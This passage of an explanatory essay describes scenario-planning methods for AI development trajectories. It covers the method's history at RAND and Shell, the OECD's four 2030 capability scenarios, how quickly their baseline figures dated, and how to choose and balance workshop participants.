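# Scenario methods for mapping possible AI development trajectories

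## What scenario exercises about AI are for

A scenario exercise is a structured way to describe several possible futures, so that an organisation can plan without knowing which will happen. Military planners developed the method in the 1950s, and the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell brought it into business around 1970. Governments and research institutes now apply it to AI. Participants in an AI exercise typically ask how fast AI systems will improve over the next few years, who will control them, and which policies would still make sense if progress were much faster or slower than most people expect.

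A **scenario** is an internally consistent account of one way the future could unfold, given stated assumptions. For example, a labour ministry might have to decide how many training places for programmers to fund up to 2030. In one scenario, AI systems can finish month-long software projects alone by 2028, firms stop hiring junior programmers, and a few years later they run short of senior ones because nobody has trained any. A **forecast** states how likely an event or value is, and someone can score it once the outcome is known. "There is a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system can complete, without help, a software project that takes a skilled engineer a month" is a forecast (the figure is illustrative). A single forecast of this kind is hard to fault, but over many of them a scorer can check whether the events a forecaster rates at 60 per cent happen about 60 per cent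 of the time. Because scoring needs a clear target, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, ask that whatever is forecast be well specified and possible to check unambiguously.

A **trajectory** is the path of AI capability over time within a scenario. In the ministry's case, AI systems might level off at projects that take an engineer a week, improve steadily until they can handle projects of a month or more, or improve faster as they help build their own successors. One trajectory can belong to several scenarios, since rapid progress looks very different in an economy where firms adopt AI at once and in one where they hesitate. Whether firms will trust an AI system with a whole project is therefore a **critical uncertainty**, a factor that matters greatly to the outcome and whose course is unknown. Planners vary these factors to make their scenarios differ.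 The number of young people who will reach working age by 2030 also matters to the ministry, but its statisticians already know it fairly precisely, so it can stay the same in every scenario.

Scenarios also differ in the question they are meant to answer. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort studies of the future by what their users need to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how someone can reach a chosen target. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, match these to predictive, explorative and normative thinking. An exploratory scenario, such as the ministry's story of the vanishing junior jobs, describes what can happen, whether or not anyone wants it. A normative scenario starts from a chosen goal and works back to the steps that would achieve it. If the ministry wanted every programmer who loses a job to AI to find a comparable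 one within a year, its planners would ask what retraining must exist by 2029 and who must start paying for it in 2027. In AI policy, normative scenarios are often called "theories of victory", which Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, describes as paths to averting an existential catastrophe. The group finds much less published work on these than on the routes to disaster. A reader who takes a normative scenario for an exploratory one will mistake a goal for a finding about what is plausible.

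The word "scenario" has no settled meaning. Börjeson and colleagues let it include predictions that come with some testing of their assumptions, but concede that early practitioners would have objected. The narrower sense, which excludes predictions, is the relevant one here.

Planners must also choose between developing several scenarios and developing one in detail. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that they typically develop a small set of contrasting scenarios, as the UK government did for AI in 2023. Others follow a single path closely, as *AI 2027* did in 2025. A set lets the ministry test its training budget against several possible futures. A single detailed scenario requires its writers to specify who does what, in which order and why, which they can skip in a half-page sketch.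 But readers easily mistake a detailed scenario for a prediction.

### From RAND to Shell

Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US military, turned to scenarios because he was impatient with calculation. Fosbrook's *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (2017) describes a 1957 RAND draft in which Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann separated two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty concerns random variation, which mathematics handles well. "Real" uncertainty arises because people start from different assumptions and want different things. For instance, RAND's computers could not settle how a strategist should weigh civilian lives against military ones.

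Kahn's remedy was to write out hypothetical chains of events and ask how each situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. Planners had almost no history of nuclear war to learn from, and a scenario could supply what Kahn called "ersatz experience", a phrase that appears in Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020). In 1961 he left RAND for the new Hudson Institute, which brought scenarios to corporations later that decade.

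Pierre Wack, then a planner at Shell's French subsidiary, knew Kahn's work and wondered whether it would suit a company. His first trial was disappointing, as Wack (1985) relates in *Scenarios*. He combined two obvious unknowns, the supply of natural gas and the future of French oil regulation, and got four scenarios that were no help in making decisions. The next rounds examined more closely what each oil-producing country needed and could do. In September 1972 his team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios in two families. In one family, oil ran short around 1975 and prices rose steeply. In the other, supply held up, and the planners wrote these scenarios largely to show managers how much they would have to believe to expect that outcome. One of them needed three miracles at once: vast discoveries in every oil province, producing countries willing to deplete their reserves to suit their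 customers, and no war or accident while the world had no spare capacity.

The presentation won over the top managers, but over the following months Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on it. He concluded, in an argument planners still cite, that every manager makes decisions using a mental model of the world built from experience, which he called the manager's "microcosm". He argued that a study of the future changes no decisions, however good it is, unless it changes this microcosm. Scenarios should therefore make managers question and rebuild their own picture of how their business works. Shell's managers pictured steadily growing demand, which the company could always meet with more wells, tankers and refineries.

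The oil shock of autumn 1973 made the method famous, but how much credit it deserves is less clear. Fosbrook calls the link between the scenarios and Shell's strategy or profits questionable, and traces much of the legend to business publishers with an interest in selling it. Wack's account also calls for some caution, because he was a participant writing a decade later, although he is unlikely to have invented the one-third figure, since it doesn't flatter him.

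### Why the method appeals for AI

AI experts disagree about where AI is going, and more information does not seem to resolve the disagreement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Language models drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and researchers directed and checked the work. Convergence Analysis cites a Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which domain experts and forecasters with strong records debated existential risks for months, but the two groups' estimates on the AI questions did not converge.

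Averaging the answers does not help much either. The median date by which AI researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between surveys in 2022 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues note that the wording of the question alone can shift such estimates by 10 to 15 years. Hearing these estimates can even leave an official less able to act. Avin (2024) warns in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* that disagreement among experts can paralyse an audience, and that interested parties can exploit the paralysis. Scenarios at least let the ministry use the disagreement, by writing down the world each camp expects and checking how its training budget would fare in each.

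Past data are also a weak guide, though not uniformly so. Forecasters like to begin with a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a class of similar past events, but no such class exists for the arrival of AI that transforms society. One analysis found that predictions in a 2019 tournament on AI progress, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, only narrowly beat chance. An earlier analysis of a different set of AI questions was more favorable, but it also concluded that such questions tend to be harder than many others. In a well-known success from 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended a line through three decades of computer chess ratings and correctly predicted that the best human player would be defeated in 1997. Similar trends exist in AI today, for example in computing power, and Sarma and colleagues think that they carry real predictive signal. Such trends work where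 the quantity is narrow and someone has measured it for years, which is not the case for the ministry's question of what firms will do with a system that nobody has yet built.

The decision also cannot wait. A programmer starting work in 2030 needs a training place well before then, and a ministry that waits for the experts to agree has in effect chosen to fund nothing new. Sarma and colleagues compare the ministry to defence planners, who may argue about how probable a given crisis is but prepare a response without waiting for agreement. The planners pick contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding.

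### The objection that scenarios cannot be shown wrong

If a ministry publishes three scenarios for AI development, calls them all plausible, and none of them happens, that doesn't show it made a mistake, because plausible things often fail to happen. If one does happen, the ministry can claim foresight. Because no outcome counts against the method, its users can't learn whether they are good at it, and whoever commissions the work has a lot of room to shape the results. The economist Robin Hanson finds scenario planning useful, but in *Rah Simple Scenarios* he suspects that part of its popularity comes from how easily insiders can get whatever conclusions they want from it.

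Scenario planners usually answer that scenarios are not forecasts and should not be judged as forecasts. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe the approach taught at Oxford's business school, in which a good scenario is plausible rather than probable. They argue that nobody can judge what is probable under deep uncertainty. A 2013 retrospective on Shell in Harvard Business Review likewise denies that prediction was ever really the point. On this view, an exercise succeeds if it exposes a hidden assumption. Ramirez and colleagues' example is Unum, a British insurer of employee benefits, whose executives expected AI to disrupt employment only moderately. Its planners built scenarios for 2040 around two uncertainties: whether AI would mainly displace workers or create skilled jobs, and how far the government would intervene.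 The executives could learn where their strategy was fragile even if Britain in 2040 resembles none of those scenarios.

The reply is a good one, but if scenarios are to be judged by their usefulness, someone has to check whether they were useful. The existing checks are not very encouraging. Two-thirds of Shell's decision centres carried on as before. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of 24 large Australian companies that must publish climate scenarios. Many of them treated the duty as a "box-ticking" exercise.

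Planners also rely on judgments of likelihood, even when they don't publish them. Wack's team considered the shortage family of scenarios the most likely. It dismissed the three miracles partly because Shell's own exploration staff put the chance of the necessary discoveries at 30 per cent in any one oil province, and very low in all of them together. By 1973 the team was treating a rapid rise in prices as certain. That claim was testable and proved correct, although the 1972 scenarios had wrongly placed the disruption in 1975.

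So scenarios and probabilities are less opposed than either camp tends to suggest. J. Peter Scoblic and the political scientist Philip Tetlock, quoted by Axios, think that scenarios are often too broad to be useful and forecasts too narrow. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposes combining them, with planners imagining the futures and forecasters judging how likely they are. Convergence Analysis divides the work similarly, using scenarios to help identify the questions worth forecasting.

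*Scenarios with Probabilities for Financial Forecasting* (Batchelor, 2021) describes some of the obstacles to assigning probabilities to scenarios. A probability for a whole account of the world in 2030 would mean little, but it is easier to estimate one for a near-term step that can be checked. If the ministry's fast scenario requires AI systems to finish week-long projects by the middle of 2027, a forecaster can estimate the probability of that step, and the ministry will know fairly soon whether to take the scenario more seriously.

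### The vocabulary of AI scenarios, and four exercises

The ministry's example uses a measure that is common in the AI debate. A system's **task time horizon** is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, often 50%, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If the horizon is eight hours at 50% reliability, the system succeeds at about half of the test tasks that take a person a working day. The system may finish in minutes, and it may still fail at other work of the same length.

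A **frontier system** is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. The definition includes unreleased systems because a developer may use a system that the public cannot, which is called **internal deployment**. If a company's engineers work for months with a model that nobody outside the company has seen, outsiders who write scenarios start from an outdated picture of what AI can do.

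**AI research automation** is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that improves AI systems, from writing code to planning and running experiments. It drives many fast trajectories through a feedback loop in which better systems speed up research and the research yields better systems. How strong that loop would be is disputed, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on it. Sarma and colleagues regard how much AI accelerates research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. They add that the leading laboratories are best placed to measure it, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signals would be far less reliable.

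*AI 2027*, the CSET workshop, the UK government's set of scenarios and a study by the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) represent the main forms of AI scenario exercise.

| Organiser | Date | Form | Number of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Government Office for Science | 2023 | Written set of contrasting futures | Five |
| AI Futures Project (*AI 2027*) | 2025 | Single detailed narrative | One, with two endings |
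| CSET | 2025 | Expert workshop | Several possible trajectories |
| OECD | 2026 | Written study of trajectories to 2030 | Four |

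## Setting the question, the time horizon and the starting evidence

Before organisers invite anyone to a scenario exercise, they have to decide whose decision it will inform, in which year the scenarios end, and whether the scenarios describe AI capability or its effects on society. They also choose the evidence that every participant receives, which forms the **baseline**, the description of present AI systems and trends from which all the scenarios start. Participants tend to accept these choices and argue about the scenarios, so a mistake in the choices can go uncorrected throughout the exercise.

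The labour ministry has a specific decision to make about training places, which narrows the work considerably because progress in software matters a great deal to that decision and progress in robotics hardly matters. Many published exercises are not written for a particular decision-maker. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) is addressed to governments in general, covers nine kinds of ability and advises policymakers to consider the full range of outcomes. The ministry can use a general map like this, but it must work out for itself which differences between the scenarios would change its budget. Organisers can easily test their question by asking the official in charge what she would do in the fastest scenario and in the slowest. If she would fund the same number of places in both, they need a different question.

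### The end year

Scenarios should run long enough for the decision they inform to take effect. If a ministry needs a year to set up a programming course and students need three to finish it, places funded in 2026 produce their first programmers in 2030, and an exercise that stops in 2028 would miss them. Scenarios for 2045 would cover more of those programmers' careers, but present evidence rules out almost nothing that far ahead.

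There is some evidence for using 2030 as the time horizon in AI scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that developers can keep increasing the computing power used for training at the present rate until about 2030, when electricity supply will probably start to limit them.

The choice of end year also determines which outcomes appear. In the OECD's fastest scenario, AI systems match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks by 2030. This extrapolation assumes that the length of software task AI systems can complete doubles repeatedly, with each doubling 10 per cent faster than the last. The OECD calls the 10 per cent relatively arbitrary. At 30 per cent, AI systems reach the same point in 2027, at 3 per cent in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037. A modest reduction in a rate that nobody can check therefore moves the outcome beyond the period the exercise covers. Some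 of the experts consulted expected slow progress up to 2030 and human-level AI in a later decade. An exercise that ends in 2030 groups them with people who doubt that AI will ever reach that level. The ministry would want to know the difference, because its trainees may still be working in the 2060s. A short note on what each scenario implies for the following decade would be enough.

Repeating a scenario exercise with the same end year shortens its time horizon. The UK Government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* and its revision, *AI Scenarios 2030*, both end in 2030, so the newer set covers a shorter period. Keeping the end year makes the two sets easier to compare, but after enough repetitions the scenarios will end before a new policy could take effect.

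### Why capability and social effects need separate treatment

Hobbs and colleagues map what AI systems can do and mostly leave the effects on jobs and public services to others. Organisers who put capabilities and effects on a single scale, from "little progress, few jobs lost" to "rapid progress, mass unemployment", assume that the effects follow automatically from the capabilities.

Suppose that AI systems in 2030 can complete a month-long software project in each of two scenarios. In one, insurers refuse to cover code that no person has checked, so firms keep hiring junior programmers to check it. In the other, insurers accept the AI systems' work and firms stop hiring juniors within a year. A ministry planning training places would need far more of them in the first scenario. Its employment statistics for that scenario would look much the same as if AI had never managed month-long projects,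 since firms would keep hiring juniors in either case. But if only the insurers are holding firms back, a change in their rules could end junior hiring within months, whereas after a technical plateau somebody would first have to build a better system.

Several exercises separate AI capability from adoption. The UK Government groups five scenarios under three capability trajectories and treats adoption as a separate uncertainty that includes how widely people use AI, how much autonomy they grant it and whether they trust it. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* combines AI progress with workforce readiness to produce four scenarios. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which compares current AI capabilities with the requirements of occupations, also warns that the actual impact will depend on adoption, regulation, organisational change and social choice.

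The two factors still influence each other. If firms adopt AI slowly, developers earn less and may be unable to pay for larger training runs, while quick productivity gains could attract more investment, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. Organisers should therefore check each combination before using it. For example, years of rapid progress with almost no paying customers would need another source of money, such as a government.

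### How the OECD built its four scenarios

The paper combines a literature review, expert interviews, foresight methods such as trend analysis and technology road mapping, and extrapolation from measured trends. It was published in February 2026, uses evidence available up to October 2025 and assigns no probabilities.

Growth in computing power is the trend with the longest record. Every year since 2010, developers have more than quadrupled the amount they use to train frontier systems, and larger systems have performed better in a fairly predictable way. The evidence on whether this will continue is mixed. OpenAI marketed GPT-4.5 as its largest model and charged 15 times as much for its output as for GPT-4o's, yet users did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o. GPT-5, however, scored 99.6 per cent on a mathematics competition on which GPT-4o scored 42 per cent. Outsiders don't know how much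 computing power went into GPT-5, so they can't tell whether its scores support building still larger systems. Public baselines often lack company data of this kind.

Developers also train AI systems to reason step by step, rewarding them for answers that a computer can check. This works well in mathematics and coding but may not carry over to tasks where a right answer is hard to recognise. Computing power for this kind of training had been growing about tenfold a year, but that pace was expected to hit a limit around 2026. It was also unclear whether AI systems would learn to retain new skills after release, whether robots would catch up, and whether algorithms would keep improving. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

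The automation of AI research was another open question. In randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, programmers with coding assistants completed 26 per cent more tasks in the same time. In a different trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers by about 20 per cent, although the developers believed they had worked faster.

The four scenarios follow from different answers to these questions:

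- **Progress Stalls.** Existing methods reach their limits soon after 2025, or investment collapses, and the AI systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. The authors compare this to passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off at about 500 knots around 1960.
- **Progress Slows.** The easy gains run out, as they did in the search for new antibiotics after the 1960s. AI systems become useful assistants for well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days.
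- **Progress Continues.** Improvement keeps its recent pace, and AI systems complete many digital tasks that take a professional about a month, with people giving only general directions.
- **Progress Accelerates.** AI systems help to build their successors and come to match or surpass people at most or all cognitive tasks, while robots still largely lag.

Each scenario comes with reasons for and against it, and with two variants. In one variant of Progress Continues, for instance, AI systems become very capable at digital work but remain poor at physical tasks.

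To make the endpoints comparable, the paper uses nine scales that the OECD calls AI Capability Indicators. "Capability scales" is a clearer name, because in scenario work an indicator usually means an observable sign of which scenario is unfolding. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped to develop five levels for each ability. Level 1 covers problems that AI has solved, such as retrieving information in a web search, and level 5 covers everything people can do with that ability. An AI system reaches a level only if it performs robustly and reliably at that level. Where no good test exists, as for much of social interaction and creativity, experts use their judgment.

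| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 in Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
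| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Software task horizon in mid-2030, at 50% reliability | 4 to 5 hours | 48 hours | 576 hours | Over 730 hours |

The scales show quickly where the scenarios differ, but they are coarse, so an ability can improve for years within level 3 without any change in its score. The last row, which comes from the trend extrapolation, is easy to misread because its longer horizons are in days and months, with each day counted as 24 hours of work. The "24 days" of Progress Continues are therefore 576 hours, or more than three months in a full-time job, although the scenario's summary describes tasks that take about a month.

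Nine specialists in computer science or robotics gave interviews, eight from universities and one from the UK's AI Security Institute. The interviewers asked what AI systems would and would not do reliably by 2030, how much human help the systems would need, and what evidence pointed either way. The experts' expectations fell between the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios, but all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. For some, this range included AI systems that surpass the most capable people by 2030. Others doubted that AI would match people even over several decades. The experts had little confidence that they could predict when particular capabilities would arrive. The scenarios were then refined in response to a review by a larger OECD expert group.

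The paper treats this uncertainty as a reason to keep all four scenarios. The uncertainty does justify a wide range, but the paper doesn't report how many experts held each view, so readers can't tell whether one expert or six considered a stall plausible. Experts who find nearly everything plausible will also reject very few scenarios, so their agreement is weak evidence that these four are the right ones.

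### How quickly the baseline aged

A shared baseline lets participants spend their time discussing where AI is going instead of what it can do today. Each figure in the baseline needs to come with the conditions under which it was obtained. Hobbs and colleagues, for example, report a test on tasks from 44 occupations in which expert graders rated the output of leading AI systems as good as or better than a human professional's 47.6 per cent of the time. The tasks were self-contained and precisely specified, and required no discussion with colleagues and little unwritten knowledge of the job, so the result does not show that AI is ready to do half of professional work.

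The figures also go out of date, and here they did so before the paper appeared. The software extrapolation starts from the 137-minute task horizon that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier systems, measured for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In the Progress Stalls scenario, the horizon levels off at double that, giving a ceiling of 274 minutes for 2030. On 29 January 2026, five days before the OECD published, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR later cut its recent values by up to 20 per cent, but even the full cut would leave 256 minutes, close to the scenario's ceiling.

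In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it had evaluated in March, to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 137 minutes, as in Progress Continues, the best system would have reached about four and a half hours by March. In Progress Slows, systems reach 48 hours, which is only about one and a half doublings above 16. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the recent doubling time at 4.2 months, for tasks at 80 per cent reliability. At that pace AI systems would reach 48 hours around October 2026, almost four years earlier than in Progress Slows. METR can't confirm whether they have reached it, because its current tasks don't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

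AI's mathematical ability improved at least as fast. On FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, the OECD baseline reports that AI systems solved 20 per cent of the problems in 2025, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. The best score on the benchmark's hardest tier was about 5 per cent in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of that tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes Epoch's June 2026 update, which addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so the OECD's 20 per cent figure came from a partly faulty test.

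Investment figures have also dated. Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that the five highest-spending US companies would invest $736 billion across 2025 and 2026. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that four companies planned to spend nearly that much in 2026 alone.

In software and mathematics, then, AI has already passed the starting point of all four scenarios, and in software it has also passed the endpoint of Progress Stalls. A stall is still possible, but it would begin from a higher level, and the authors mention that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. This changes the slowest case the ministry has to plan for. A stall used to mean AI systems that complete about half of the tasks that take a programmer half a day. Now the length of those tasks would be at least two working days. The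 authors estimate that the tasks AI can complete with 80 per cent reliability are five to ten times shorter, so firms could depend on AI only for much shorter tasks. Neither measurement is a guide to robots or social skills, where the consulted experts expected slower progress.

### Remedies and what they cost

Organisers can date every figure, which takes little work beyond tracing each number to its source. A single date for the whole document is not enough. The OECD paper gives October 2025 as its cut-off, but its capability ratings date from November 2024, and reasoning systems improved greatly in between. Its tables also present the changes in score as changes "from 2025". With a date on each figure, readers can see when one is old, though someone still has to find the new one.

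A fixed review date gives somebody that job. If task horizons double every 4.2 months and the ministry reviews its baseline every six, they will have grown by a factor of about 2.7 between reviews. But reviews take staff and expert time, and they slip. The OECD planned to update its ratings at the beginning of 2026 and to survey experts monthly, but in June the project's page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, showed no new ratings. A baseline is also harder to revise once others have built on it, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* did with *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. And if the ministry revises its scenarios during a budget round, officials may end up comparing spending plans based on different assumptions about AI.

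Ranges help with uncertain measurements, but a range based on an old figure goes out of date too. Organisers could extend it to the level they expect by the day of the workshop, for example "two to six hours at the last measurement, and up to ten by the time we meet". But this adds a small forecast to what should be a description of the present. It also lets one participant start from two hours and another from ten, so they may mistake a disagreement about today for one about 2030.

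A scenario's endpoint can also be defined relative to its starting point. Progress Stalls ends at double the starting horizon, so anyone can quickly recalculate its endpoint when METR publishes a new figure. Updating the narrative takes longer. AI systems in that scenario need detailed prompting and lose track of long tasks. If the new starting horizon is 16 hours, someone has to decide which of these weaknesses remain and revise the narrative to match.

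## Choosing the participants

A scenario exercise depends on judgments that no baseline can supply, such as which weaknesses of current AI systems will remain in 2030. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews methods that AI developers could borrow from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It points out that scenario analysis offers no guidance on which driving forces to choose or how to combine them, so the results depend largely on what the participants know.

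A 2009 workshop on human-level AI failed to produce the roadmap with agreed milestones that its organisers wanted. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, the workshop had only 13 participants, all chosen because human-level AI was their main research focus. They tended to argue for roadmaps that matched their own work. The organisers concluded afterwards that there were many possible routes and no way to tell in advance which was easiest, so a more varied panel might not have agreed either, but it would have included people who weren't defending a route of their own.

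### Starting from the disputes

It is better to begin with the disputes that could change the decision. Organisers often begin instead with a list of well-known names, or with a quota for universities, companies and government. The labour ministry has at least three such disputes: whether AI systems will finish month-long software projects by 2028, whether automating AI research will speed up progress much, and whether firms will trust an AI system with a whole project. For each dispute, the organisers look for people who have argued either side and enter them in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each dispute.

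The grid helps the organisers spot missing combinations of views. If everyone who expects rapid progress also expects firms to adopt AI quickly, nobody in the room will argue that AI systems could finish month-long projects while insurers refuse to cover the code. The organisers then have to find at least one person who holds this view, and preferably two, because a lone dissenter may give way. If one dispute matters far more than the others, they can recruit equally from both sides, as researchers do in an adversarial collaboration, where opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

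Next, the organizers check for missing disciplines, countries and affected groups. Machine learning researchers know how AI systems fail, but probably not how an insurer would price the failure. Experts from California may know little about Chinese developers, or about how firms in the ministry's country hire. Junior programmers and the colleges that train them will be affected by the decision, and they also have useful knowledge. The head of a college can tell the ministry how long it takes to find teachers for a new course, although she can't judge what AI will do in 2028 any better than anyone else.

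It therefore helps to write down what each kind of participant should contribute. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a pilot workshop on AI in biosurveillance, the monitoring of biological threats. The organisers planned it using a table of these contributions. They wanted technology experts for their knowledge of current capabilities and limits, and security experts for their knowledge of how adversaries might misuse the technology. On the day, they formed groups of four or five and tried to include at least one person from each category in every group.

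Even a deliberately varied panel has gaps. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) drew on 19 experts chosen for diversity, but it warns that its findings may give too little weight to fields and regions with few participants.

### Three ways of finding people

Filling a grid by invitation is a form of **purposive selection**, in which organisers choose people for what they know or believe. The main bias comes from the organisers, who can invite only people they have heard of and who decide which disputes count. The organisers of the workshop for *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recruited 14 experts through individual outreach and professional networks, aiming for a balance of sectors and expertise. Eight of the 14 worked on cybersecurity and AI. That may well suit a workshop on AI security, but it shows that a panel drawn from industry, government and civil society can still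 lean towards one field.

An **open call** lets anyone register, so it can reach people the organisers don't know, but it mostly attracts people who already care about the subject. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026) reports on an online workshop about how computing teachers should assess students who have access to AI. The teachers chose whether to register and which discussion to join, so the report over-represents those who already believed that something must change and under-represents those who had concluded that little needs to. Some teachers may have stayed away because of the constraints the workshop was discussing, and the report would then miss their problems. Geography can also distort the result. The workshops behind *Reshaping Undergraduate Computer Science Education in the Generative AI Era* (2026) also relied on self-selected participants, and about half of the students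 came from institutions in Singapore.

In **snowball sampling**, each participant suggests others. This is useful when there is no public list of the people needed, such as engineers who work on AI research automation inside companies. But people tend to name colleagues and others whose judgment they respect. If the ministry starts with five people who expect rapid acceleration and each suggests three more, it may end up with 20 people who all expect it, and mistake their agreement for a finding. Starting with several people who don't know one another reduces this problem, as does asking each participant to name the most persuasive person who disagrees with them.

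The ministry could invite most of its panel by purposive selection, use snowball sampling where the grid has empty cells, and reserve a few places for junior programmers who answer an open call. Recruiting this way takes time, which may explain some of the interest in simulated panels such as the one in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), where one AI system simulates five experts.

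### Group size and refusals

The right number of participants depends on the format. Gruetzemacher and Paradice give a figure of roughly 20 people for workshops in scenario network mapping, a method that links 30 to 50 scenarios in a diagram. They also mention panels of up to 500 for the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions in writing, read one another's anonymous reasons and then revise their answers. Hundreds of people can answer in writing, but people in a discussion have to take turns. In an hour, 20 people get three minutes each, while five people get 12. In the online workshop for computing teachers, some rooms had 20 participants and skipped the introductions, while others had four and worked through every question.

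However, a group of five can't include both sides of several disputes as well as the people affected. For most exercises, a panel of about 20 that does much of its work in groups of four or five is a reasonable compromise.

Even in small groups, people may defer to whoever has the highest status, a bias that *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* lists among its limitations. A junior official who has just heard a famous scientist predict rapid acceleration is unlikely to say that she puts the chance at 10 per cent. Organisers can collect estimates before anyone speaks. In the workshop for *AI Security Priorities*, participants rated each project on their own before discussing their reasons.

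Many of the people invited will decline. In one interview study with AI researchers, 25 of the 182 people invited took part. A low response does the most damage when one side declines more often than the other. Suppose a ministry invites 15 people who expect rapid acceleration and 15 who doubt it. Twelve of the first group accept but only eight of the doubters, because the rest see no point in spending a day on something they don't believe in. The group is then unintentionally weighted towards people who expect acceleration. To prevent this, organisers can keep a reserve list for each side and replace anyone who declines with someone of the same view.

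Organizers should also ask people who decline for their reasons, since the terms of participation may have put them off. The experts who contributed to *AI Security Priorities* were unpaid, which is easier for a salaried researcher than for a freelance programmer who loses a day's income. Koessler and Schuett note that some outside experts may refuse to sign the non-disclosure agreement that a company requires before sharing internal information.

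### Company shares and other interests

An employee of an AI company may know more than any other participant about how fast AI has progressed, but may also own shares in the company, which could rise if investors expect rapid progress. Cass-Beggs and da Mota address a similar problem in *AI National Security Scenarios*. The paper advises caution about some leading companies' claims to be on track for human-level AI as early as 2027, because companies may have reasons to exaggerate. It adds that whistleblowers, independent experts and traders on prediction markets consider similar dates plausible. Checking an interested party's claim against the views of people with different interests is sensible, but the check is weaker if those people formed their views partly by listening to the companies.

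It can be hard to tell how a participant's interests will bias what they say. An AI company's employee might exaggerate progress to please investors and play down its dangers to avoid regulation. Former employees may still hold shares. An academic may depend on a company for computing power, a consultant may sell advice on adopting AI, and a charity may raise money by appealing to public concern about it.

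If the ministry excluded everyone with a stake, it would lose many of the people who know most. Instead, it can ask candidates to declare their employer, shares, grants and consulting work before it confirms their places. It can then make sure that each side of a dispute includes at least one person who does not stand to gain from being believed.

The organisers' own commitments also matter. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop about AI systems that carry out AI research with little human involvement. The Safe AI Forum, which promotes international cooperation on AI safety, brought together 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking in various jurisdictions. The workshop took up one of the red lines, or limits that AI development should not cross, from a dialogue the forum had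 hosted in Beijing in March 2024. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) describes that dialogue. Four of the workshop paper's 13 authors work for the forum, and none lists a commercial AI developer as an employer.

The recommendations may still be right, and the authors state their affiliations. But someone who thinks the danger is remote may have seen little reason to attend a workshop on how to contain it, and the paper doesn't explain how the forum chose the participants, what conflicts of interest they had or who declined. Readers can use it as a considered proposal from people who take the risk seriously, but not to judge how many experts share that view.

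### What readers need to know about a panel

The Canadian workshop that Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe took place in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. Its hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day on scenarios for 2030. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear if they don't reveal who said it or where that person works.

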